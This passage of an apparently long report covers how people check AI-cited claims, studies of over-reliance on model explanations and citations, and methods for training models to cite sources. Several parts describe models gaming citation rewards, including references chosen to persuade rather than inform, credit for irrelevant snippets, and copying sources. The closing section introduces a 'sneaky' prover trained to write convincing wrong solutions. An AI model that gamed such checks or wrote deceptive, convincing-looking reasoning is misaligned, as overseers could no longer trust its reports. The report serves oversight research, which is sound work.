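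Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised precision to 91.0% and recall to 69.6%. With 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points on recall, the recall gains could be luck, but the repairs take so little effort that they are worth trying anyway.

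### How many claims people should check

If a fraction f of claims is bad and a person checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad claim is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 5%, checking 20 claims gives a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, and checking 59 gives a 95% chance. At a failure rate of 1%, a 95% chance requires 299 checks. Someone who checks 59 claims and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 1%.

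With exact quotes, 59 checks take half an hour at the illustrative 30 seconds each used earlier. The same number of checks would take more than 24 hours at the 25 minutes per claim that the PhD-level specialists needed.

The formula assumes a large pool of claims. In a single report with 40 claims, two of them bad, checking 20 gives a 76% chance of finding at least one bad claim. A 95% chance requires checking 31, so the reviewer might as well check all 40. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every bad claim they check. If they catch only 60%, the effective f drops from 5% to 3%, the formula's chance for 20 checks falls to 46%, and reaching 95% takes 99 checks instead of 59. Finally, claims from the same report tend to fail together, for example because they rely on one misread source. Checking 59 claims from 59 different reports therefore provides more information about a system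 than checking 59 from one report.

### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

An automatic checker can score every claim, but its own errors distort the total. Let s be the share of supported claims that it accepts (its sensitivity) and c the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (its specificity). If the true share of supported claims is t, the checker will accept

a = s·t + (1 − c)(1 − t).

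Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that accepts 90% of correct claims (s = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (c = 0.7). With this checker, an acceptance rate of 60% means that 50% of the claims are correct, and a rate of 84% means that 90% are. The checker overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above, so the gap between good and bad systems looks smaller than it is.

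To estimate s and c, people have to label some claims that the checker has also judged. With labels for 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the corrected 50% above would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, however many claims the checker scored.

In the clinical test, two of the researchers each labeled 70 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts: 30 it had called fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. One researcher agreed with all 30 verdicts of full support but judged 4 of the 30 partly supported claims to be fully supported. The sample needs reweighting because, across all 14 models, the checker called 3,902 claims fully supported and 3,027 partly supported. If it was wrong about 4 in 30 of the partly supported claims, about 4,306 claims were fully supported, and the checker identified 90.6% of them. Applying s = 0.906 and c = 1 raises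 claude-opus-5's score from 37.1% to 40.9%. The other researcher's labels give 42.0%.

The correction is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same test, so the checker's errors do not explain the model's low score. However, by the sampling formula, 30 correct verdicts out of 30 are still compatible with a checker error rate of up to about 9.5%.

The correction also assumes that s and c are the same in the labeled sample and the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it applies error rates from 164 labeled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. A checker that reads short guideline quotes well may do worse on long web pages, so each kind of material needs its own labeled sample.

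Weak checkers cause a different problem, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. When s + c is close to 1, the formula divides by a number near zero. With s = 0.6 and c = 0.5, if a is off by one point, the answer is off by ten. An alternative starts with the score people gave the labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the checker's scores on that sample and on the full set. If people accept 50% of the sample, and the checker accepts 58% of the sample and 60% of the full set, the simplest version of this estimate is 52%. It is often more precise, but Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labeled sample has a different mix of claims from the full set.

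If a checker finds no failures, either there are none or it can't detect them. No formula can show which is true, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that you need independent human labels to find out.

### Spending a limited checking budget

These corrections improve the total but don't show which claims are wrong. To catch individual errors with limited resources, a system has to choose which claims get the more resource-intensive check. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) describe a system that sends each answer to one of several lightweight checkers, which returns a score. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the resource-intensive check. It uses the results to adjust the thresholds and to shift work toward the lightweight checker with the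 best balance of resource use and accuracy.

The system also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers for the thorough check. Without these audits, it would never detect the quick checker's confident mistakes. Because audits are rare, each one must carry more weight. If the system audits 5% of accepted answers, each error it finds there counts as about 20 errors.

In a test on 400 competition math problems, the expensive check cost 1 and the two cheap ones cost 0.1 and 0.2. The method cost 0.31 per answer and wrongly accepted 16% of the incorrect answers. Using either cheap checker alone, with the expensive check still available, cost 0.34 to 0.37 and wrongly accepted 58% to 77%. The target error rate was 20%, which would be far too high for medical citations. The cheap checkers were small, old models, and the tasks were math, logic and trivia, so the method's savings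 on citations are unknown.

The random audits would be useful there anyway. If people do the audits, the same labels can also supply the checker's error rates for the correction above, as long as the calculation weights each label by how likely the system was to select it.

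## Testing whether pointers help people catch errors

A pointer to the right passage doesn't help if the reader still accepts a wrong claim. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong claim because of how the model presents it, for instance with a confident explanation or a row of citations. To test whether a kind of pointer reduces or increases over-reliance, experimenters choose claims they know to be right or wrong, show them to people, and record which ones people accept.

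### How the test works

Experimenters collect claims, including some known to be wrong. They randomly assign participants to groups that see the same claims with different supporting material, such as a quote, a whole document or nothing. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read sources are probably already more careful. For each group, the experimenters measure the time spent per claim, the share of correct claims people accept and the share of wrong claims they catch. The same design can test debates between models, or reasoning from models trained to make it easy to follow.

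The errors can be a model's own mistakes or planted ones. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike recommends planting flaws when nobody knows for certain how good the original output was. The damaged copy is almost certainly worse than the original, so an overseer who prefers it has missed something. Leike warns that planted flaws are hard to make look natural. If they are cruder than a model's own errors, people will catch more errors in the test than they would in practice.

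Planting errors also reduces the number of claims people have to judge. Suppose people catch 60% of errors with one kind of pointer and 80% with another. At the usual significance level, a study needs about 80 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of claims are wrong, each group has to judge 1,600 claims, which takes 13 hours at 30 seconds each or 667 hours at 25 minutes each. If planting errors raises the share to 30%, each group needs only about 270 claims.

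### Why overall accuracy can mislead

In this invented example, people judge 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| | Without pointers | With pointers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong answers caught | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 6 |

Overall accuracy rises by 10 points even though three times as many errors go uncaught. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also score 90%.

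Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that avoids this problem. They first record whether a reader can judge each answer correctly without seeing the model's justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the reader accepts or rejects unaided, and wrong answers that the reader accepts or rejects unaided. If v₁ to v₄ are the reader's accuracy in each group once the justification is visible, the score is

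v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

Accepting every answer scores 50%, the same as guessing. A simpler version averages the first two rows of the table, which gives 80% without pointers and 68% with them. The two rows are still worth reporting separately, because missing an error and rejecting a correct answer rarely do equal harm.

### Documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ran this kind of test with 162 people in the United States, 54 in each of three groups. Participants judged 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had used a model to generate plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail.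 Some were still far from subtle, such as one that moved a Scottish study to Alberta, Canada.

The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword-search method ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation, without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
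| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (implied) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (implied) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If A is the share of right answers accepted and D the share of wrong answers caught, then

accuracy = 0.7A + 0.3D
acceptance = 0.7A + 0.3(1 − D).

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3(2D − 1). For the explanation group the difference is −0.057, so D is about 40%.

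The groups' overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.08), but their success at catching errors differed by very large margins. The paper reports these differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, for which 0.8 is conventionally large. The explanation group was worse at catching errors than the full-article group (d = 1.18) and the passage group (d = 1.78). The passage group took less time than the full-article group (d = 0.62), and the explanation group saved more time (d = 0.98).

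People took 7.6 seconds less per answer with explanations than with passages, which saves nearly 13 minutes over 100 answers. If 30 of those answers were wrong, people with explanations would miss about 12 more errors, or roughly one for each minute saved.

Participants didn't notice the problem. Their average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group, and they trusted all three kinds of supporting material about equally. But the explanation group trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article and 4.3 in the group given passages.

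The explanations were a harsh test because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, even wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The study therefore shows the danger of presenting one-sided arguments as an independent check. An AI that actually looks for errors may help, as one seemed to help the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study.

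But the group given passages rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain all the evidence. On answers that listed or summarized several points, accuracy was also somewhat lower with passages than with the full article. The difference was not significant, but with 54 people per group, a real loss of a few points remains possible.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found harm from explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge tricky claims based on Wikipedia, half of them false. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and reached the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims.

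| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Many said it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

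People who saw both the explanation and the passages it cited spent as long on each claim as people who saw only the passages, but they still caught fewer of GPT-3.5's mistakes. With only 16 people per group, the 11-point gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that the explanation helped. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance on GPT-3.5 but made them less accurate when it was right.

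### Highlights

Highlighting can cause over-reliance even though it adds no text to the answer. *HoT* used matching colors to link facts in a model's reasoning to the same facts in the question. Each of 63 students judged 10 answers, either all with highlights or all without. Half the answers in the pool were wrong, and the models had made the errors themselves.

Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised the share of right answers that students accepted from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered the share of wrong answers that students caught from 72.2% to 54.8%. One question was how many field goals a football kicker had made in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted two and answered "two". The highlights drew attention to the field goals the model had counted, while the error was that it had missed the third.

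*HoT* argues that highlights still help overall because models are usually right, and estimates an average gain of 3.3 points in people's accuracy across 17 benchmarks. These real data show the same pattern as the invented table. At the rates measured, highlights raise overall accuracy whenever more than about 75% of answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, readers with highlights reject about five fewer right answers, accept nearly two more wrong ones, and save 25 minutes. Leaving the time aside, highlights are then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times the harm of rejecting a right one.

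The true effect may be smaller. If a student did not decide within two minutes, the researchers counted the student as having judged the answer "incorrect". The slower group probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

### Citations and trust

People may also trust an answer more just because it has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. In some groups, the citations were relevant pages that the researchers found by searching the web for the finished answer, and in others they were pages from earlier participants' questions.

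After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The paper concludes that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13 gain is small compared with the standard errors of about 0.09 on the estimates behind it. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is much stronger. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

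People hovered over the citations, which revealed the web address, in only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Either doubtful people check more or checking creates doubt, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The first explanation fits better with the finding that people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. The study did not score whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

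### How often people open pointers

In ordinary use, people open pointers even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary, and people clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to those pages. This slightly undercounts clicks because the researchers recorded at most three sources per summary. Many searches also don't need checking, but readers who never open a source can't benefit from it.

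Asking people to judge accuracy makes them check references only slightly more often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students answers from nine chatbots and asked them to evaluate the accuracy, without mentioning references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with hover and click rates of about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, which is one reason not to use preference votes to measure checking.

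People say they are more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 US AI users reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), most said they verify responses at least some of the time. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, gives reason to treat such answers with caution. In its survey, 86.7% of respondents reported verifying references, yet 41.5% admitted to risky practices, and the paper suggests that people may have overstated their diligence.

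In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer against other sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more often, but it made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

These low rates limit how much even an excellent pointer can help. The passage group caught 81% of errors, but that figure comes from people who looked at the supporting material, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had mostly ignored it. If people open 10% of pointers and catch 81% of the errors behind them, they catch only about 8% of all errors this way. The total could be higher, because people will notice some other errors unaided and may open pointers where they are suspicious.

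Few people click source links, so showing the passage next to the claim should help more than improving the link. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence built into the page, for example in a dropdown. Confidence ratings are riskier to add. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

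### What lay participants can show about experts

Most of these participants were crowdworkers or students who spent a few minutes on unfamiliar topics. The results should apply best to overseers in a similar position, including experts who review work outside their field. Irons and colleagues note that professional data curators may care more about errors and be less willing to accept an AI's explanation.

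Experts may also have less to gain. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test judge answers to competition math problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference was about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance. The same reasoning raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% among AI raters that had to respond without thinking first. Supporting material probably helps most when the overseer could not have worked out the answer alone.

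Code review is closer to expert work, but the evidence is limited. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike described in the 2024 talk, people judged whether code was correct without running it, some with help from a model trained to point out bugs. Those with help did better on average, but the difference was within the noise.

None of these experiments reproduces an expert's normal working conditions. An engineer may review hundreds of changes from the same model before finding a serious error. By then, the engineer may have learned where the model tends to fail, but may also have stopped looking for errors. A test in which 30% to 50% of answers are wrong gives people reason to stay alert, so it may overstate how many errors they would catch on the job. But an engineer who has to fix the resulting failures has a stronger reason to check than a participant paid $12 an hour to judge facts about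 birds.

A better test would plant a few realistic errors in experts' ordinary work over several weeks and randomly assign different kinds of pointers. The experimenters would need to record every planted error so they could remove any that the reviewers missed before anyone relied on the work.

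## Training models to attach sources and quotes

Models usually cite sources when told to, but in the clinical test many of their genuine quotes supported only part of the claim. Developers can train models to do better by scoring their citations. The score might depend on whether a source exists, whether a quote is exact, whether the quote supports the claim, or just whether a rater liked the answer. A model that improves on one of these may not improve on the others.

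### WebGPT

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model had to collect evidence as it browsed so that raters could judge accuracy without researching every answer themselves. At each step it issued a command, such as search, follow a link, scroll or quote. The quote command saved an extract along with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts.

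Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People using the same browser supplied about 6,000 demonstrations, and raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. OpenAI used this data in four ways:

1. The model learned to imitate the demonstrators' commands.
2. A reward model learned raters' preferences from about 16,000 of the comparisons.
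3. Reinforcement learning trained the main model to raise its reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation model.
4. At answer time, the system wrote up to 64 answers and returned the one with the highest score.

The best WebGPT system skipped the third step, reinforcement learning, and instead selected the best of 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to the imitation model's single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning, and combining the two methods added little. They also preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's references because Reddit answers rarely have any.

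Raters could record other judgments about each answer, but training used only their overall verdict. No part of the score measured whether each reference supported its sentence, so a well-written answer could win despite a weak citation.

Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. An early sign was that WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. They also worried that citations would make wrong answers look authoritative, and the later experiment by Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raise trust.

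### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that had to support each answer with an exact quote. The model wrote a claim, the title of a document and a quote from it. As it wrote the quote, software blocked any text that departed from the document. Without this constraint, the model's quotes were exact only about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

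Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported. To count as supported, the quote had to convince them that the whole answer was true without any further information. They then chose the better of two answers. Training went through a loop:

1. The original model wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and the researchers used about 5,000 that raters had judged to be good.
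2. The model trained briefly on answers that were both plausible and supported.
3. A smaller reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters preferred and whether an answer was both plausible and supported.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the main model to raise the reward model's score.
5. Raters judged the new model's answers, which became training data for the next round.

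DeepMind ran the loop four times on short factual questions and twice more on requests for explanations. The table shows the share of final answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Without reinforcement learning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
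| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answer and evidence chosen by people | 83.5% | – |

Reinforcement learning added about 10 points to the first answer. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers added 30 points on factual questions and 22 on explanations, so the reward model was more useful for choosing answers than for training the model that wrote them. But generating 64 answers to return one takes a lot of computation. Each column is based on only about 120 questions, so the 5-point difference between the two best systems on factual questions could be due to chance.

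The reward model's input included the quote but not the rest of the document, because users would see only the quote. It therefore could not detect quotes taken out of context, and a misleading extract could score as well as a fair one.

### When to decline

GopherCite also said "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), describes this as a core contribution. The main model never learned to decline, since its training always required an answer. An operator can make the system more or less cautious by moving the threshold, without retraining. WebGPT instead learned from demonstrations that included some evasive answers, so the model itself determined how often it declined.

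When GopherCite answered only 70% of questions, the share of good answers rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. This is what those rates imply for 100 questions of each kind:

| | Good answers | Poor answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, answering all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual questions, answering 70 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, answering all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
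| Explanations, answering 70 | 56 | 14 | 30 |

By declining to answer some factual questions, the system loses 17 good answers and avoids 13 poor ones. That is worthwhile if a poor answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On explanations, it loses 11 good answers and avoids 19 poor ones, so the threshold falls to about 0.6 times.

But a "good" answer here only has to be plausible and supported, and declining to answer some questions doesn't prevent answers that are well supported but false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to lead people and models to repeat misconceptions. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative, compared with 21.2% for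 the original model, which gave no evidence.

The format contributed to this failure. Few documents state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of a true answer. GopherCite did better when someone had written a rebuttal. For example, it found an article explaining that people use all of their brain, not 10% of it. A short quote is also poor evidence for a negative claim such as "No US president was ever an AI researcher", because verifying it would require checking every president's occupation.

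WebGPT gave true and informative answers to 54% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its raters had instructions to favor trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever Google Search returned. That may explain some of the difference, but the two systems also used different models and raters. Both teams suggested addressing one-sided sourcing through debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim.

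### Quote-Tuning

Human ratings are slow to collect. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone et al., 2025) replaces them with a program that measures how much of an answer appears word for word in a trusted collection of text, in this case Wikipedia. Its method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to repeat more of the reliable text it memorized from its training data. The model is given no documents to read.

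The program divides an answer into every possible run of 25 characters and looks each one up in a compact index of Wikipedia. The quoting score is

score = (25-character runs found in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character runs in the answer).

For each of 20,000 questions, the model writes several answers. The method picks two whose quoting scores differ by more than a set margin and whose lengths are within about 10% of each other, and discards the question if no pair qualifies. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one. In one pair about whether *Jeopardy!* is older than *Wheel of Fortune*, both answers reached the right conclusion. The higher-scoring answer (31.4% against 2.0%) credited Merv Griffin with both shows, while the other gave *Wheel of Fortune* a second creator, "Roy Leonard".

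The quoting score of Llama 2, a small open model, rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those in training and from 26.8% to 41.4% on ELI5 questions. The score rose from 25.7% to 59.2% when the task was to continue a Wikipedia passage. The model lost less than two points on each of four tests of general ability. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, although the training never measured truth. The share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, which the researchers attribute to the model declining to answer more often.

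Without the length rule, answers became about 10% shorter, because the model's own samples that quoted most tended to be shorter.

Quote-Tuning rewards answers for the share of their 25-character runs that appear in Wikipedia, not for relevance, truth or long quotes. A run is about four or five words, so many short fragments can score as well as one continuous passage. If a model joined two genuine 100-character fragments into a false sentence, 152 of its 176 runs would be in Wikipedia, for a score of 86%. The answer comes without a link, so a reader needs the lookup program to see which words are quotes and another search to find the source article.

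### Rewards for finding the right paper

Most of the newer systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this to passages from computer science papers with one citation removed. A model with 4 billion parameters gets up to five actions to search an index of scientific papers, inspect the results and choose one. The reward is 1 if it chooses the removed citation and 0 otherwise. The model can't invent a reference because it can choose only from papers its searches returned.

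After training on 350 passages, the model found the right paper 59.8% of the time, up from 49.4%. The larger GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% with the same tools, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model almost eight times the size, scored 72.0%. All of these figures may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only passages whose cited paper had turned up in at least one search using the passage's own words.

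The reward is reliable only if the author chose the cited paper well. The model gets no reward for citing a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and it gets the full reward for citing a paper that the author misread. Choi and colleagues leave checking for support to a later stage.

### Rewards for supporting each claim

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open 8-billion-parameter research agent of the same name. The agent wraps each cited claim in a tag naming the search snippet that supports it, usually a short extract or paragraph. It gets a score for how well the snippets support its claims.

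Another model scores each claim in two ways. Recall, r, is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation has p = 1, with r = 0 if it needed a citation and r = 1 if it did not. The score for the claim is

F = 2rp / (r + p),

or 0 when both are 0. If F̄ is the average over all claims and V is the share of cited snippets that really exist in the search results, the citation reward is

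0.6F̄ + 0.4V.

Suppose an answer contains four claims and every snippet it cites exists.

| Claim | r | p | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Needs a citation but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linking sentence that needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.8. If every claim in an answer needed a citation and the model cited only real but irrelevant snippets, the reward would still be 0.4, compared with 0 if it cited nothing. The scoring model also reads all of a claim's snippets together, so adding an irrelevant snippet to a good one usually doesn't lower the reward. The reward also doesn't measure whether the source is reliable.

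The citation reward is only one part of DR Tulu's training. The main reward comes from a list of criteria for each question. Another model writes these criteria after searching the web and updates them as training proceeds. Smaller rewards encourage the agent to search up to three times and to use the right format.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average over four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's much larger Deep Research system at 64.9. On the benchmark that also scores citations, its score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The citation reward may not explain that gain, because Shao and colleagues split one training run in two, with and without the reward, and found comparable performance. In the main run, they used it for only the first 650 steps. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had learned from about 16,000 examples how to cite, which may have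 left little for the reward to improve.

*DEEPRUBRIC* uses an adapted version of the same per-claim score, so it also penalizes factual claims without a citation. When models are rewarded for support, they can raise their scores by copying their sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by crediting only supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

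### Rewards for a connected chain of evidence

Some questions take several steps to answer. To find out who designed the bridge in a certain poet's birthplace, an agent has to identify the town, then the bridge, then the designer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for documenting each step. Before training, a model breaks each question into single facts with blanks for the unknown names. For a fact to count, the agent's final response must fill in the blanks, the pages it cites must support the completed fact, and other supported facts must connect it to the final answer. The last condition stops the agent from getting credit for a true fact about an unrelated town.

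The total reward works out to

R = C(0.7 + 0.3E),

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the share of facts documented, relative to the best attempt in the group. A correct answer without evidence earns 0.7, the best-documented correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are.

The researchers compared this reward with one for correct answers alone. When the larger of their two models could read and write up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), its accuracy averaged over four search benchmarks was 43.0% with the evidence reward and 37.0% without it. Its accuracy before reinforcement learning was 37.6%, so rewarding only correct answers had not helped at that length. These figures measure correct answers, not citation quality.

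This reward does less than DR Tulu's to train agents to show readers where each claim comes from. The scoring model checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so the agent doesn't have to show which page supports which fact. The agent also isn't penalized for citing irrelevant pages, although the scoring program extracts at most 20 links to stop agents from citing everything they find. Statements that don't correspond to a step in the question don't affect the reward.

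Other systems reward the choice of citation more directly. *SelfCite* removes the cited text and checks how likely the model is to write the same response. If the citation is necessary, the response should become less likely. It then keeps only the cited text, and if the citation is sufficient, the response should stay likely. The reward needs no human labels and improved citation scores by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of questions about long documents.

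Rewarding a model only for correct answers does little to improve its citations. In *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains models to cite documents containing images, citation precision rose slightly without a citation reward but soon stopped improving. With a citation reward, it kept rising, including on material unlike the training data. Khan and Bhuyan found no measurable change in how search agents used sources after training that rewarded only correct answers.

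### Citing while writing or afterwards

WebGPT collected its quotes before it wrote an answer. ATTRICITE does the opposite and looks for a source for a passage that already exists. GopherCite is somewhere in between. It produced the answer and quote together, but the answer came first, so the probability of the pair was

P(answer, quote) = P(answer) × P(quote | answer),

given the question and the documents. The model therefore chose each quote to fit an answer it had already written. Menick and colleagues note that nothing in their method ensures that the quote was the reason for the answer.

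They also tested simple ways of adding evidence after an answer had been written. For factual questions, they took correct answers written by people and used keyword matching to find the closest sentence in the relevant Wikipedia article. Raters judged 51.3% of these answers both plausible and supported by the evidence, compared with 83.5% when a person had chosen the evidence. Some of the gap arises because people usually chose a whole paragraph rather than a single sentence.

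For explanations, 20.7% of answers passed when the original model wrote its own quotes, compared with 42.1% when software matched a passage to the finished answer. After the full training, the model that wrote its own quotes reached 46.3% on its first answer and 66.9% when the system picked the best of 16. This doesn't show that citing while writing is better, because nobody trained the system that matched passages afterwards. A modern search agent would also find far better sources than keyword matching does, and *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* reported results that favored adding citations afterwards.

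The main advantage of citing while writing is that training can change the claim as well as the source. If a model can find evidence only that a drug "may" help, it can learn to write "may". ATTRICITE can't change the passage, so if no paper supports it, even the best available citation is a bad one. Its reward also encourages guessing, because choosing a wrong paper earns 0, the same as choosing none. A system that adds citations afterwards needs something like GopherCite's threshold so that it can leave a claim uncited, and someone then has to correct or delete the claim.

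## Training models to write reasoning a weaker checker can follow

Some claims have no source to cite because the model worked them out. Suppose two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. If a model concludes that each roommate owes $75, an overseer has to check the reasoning. Reasoning is legible if a less capable checker can follow it easily and judge it correctly.

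Following an argument is easier than judging it. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), a second model read the first model's reasoning and reached the same conclusion on most questions. The lowest rate of agreement was 80.5%, on multiple-choice questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. But a model that accepts whatever conclusion the reasoning leads to will also accept wrong ones.

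Strong models do not by default write reasoning that weaker models can follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models longer and longer openings from 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 models and measured how often the weaker models then answered correctly. Leading open models did relatively poorly on this test, and they also did poorly on measures of efficiency, such as length, repetition and switching back and forth between strategies.

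### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. The tasks were grade-school math problems with known answers. The large model, called the prover, is asked to write either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong solutions that look right (the sneaky role). The small model, called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

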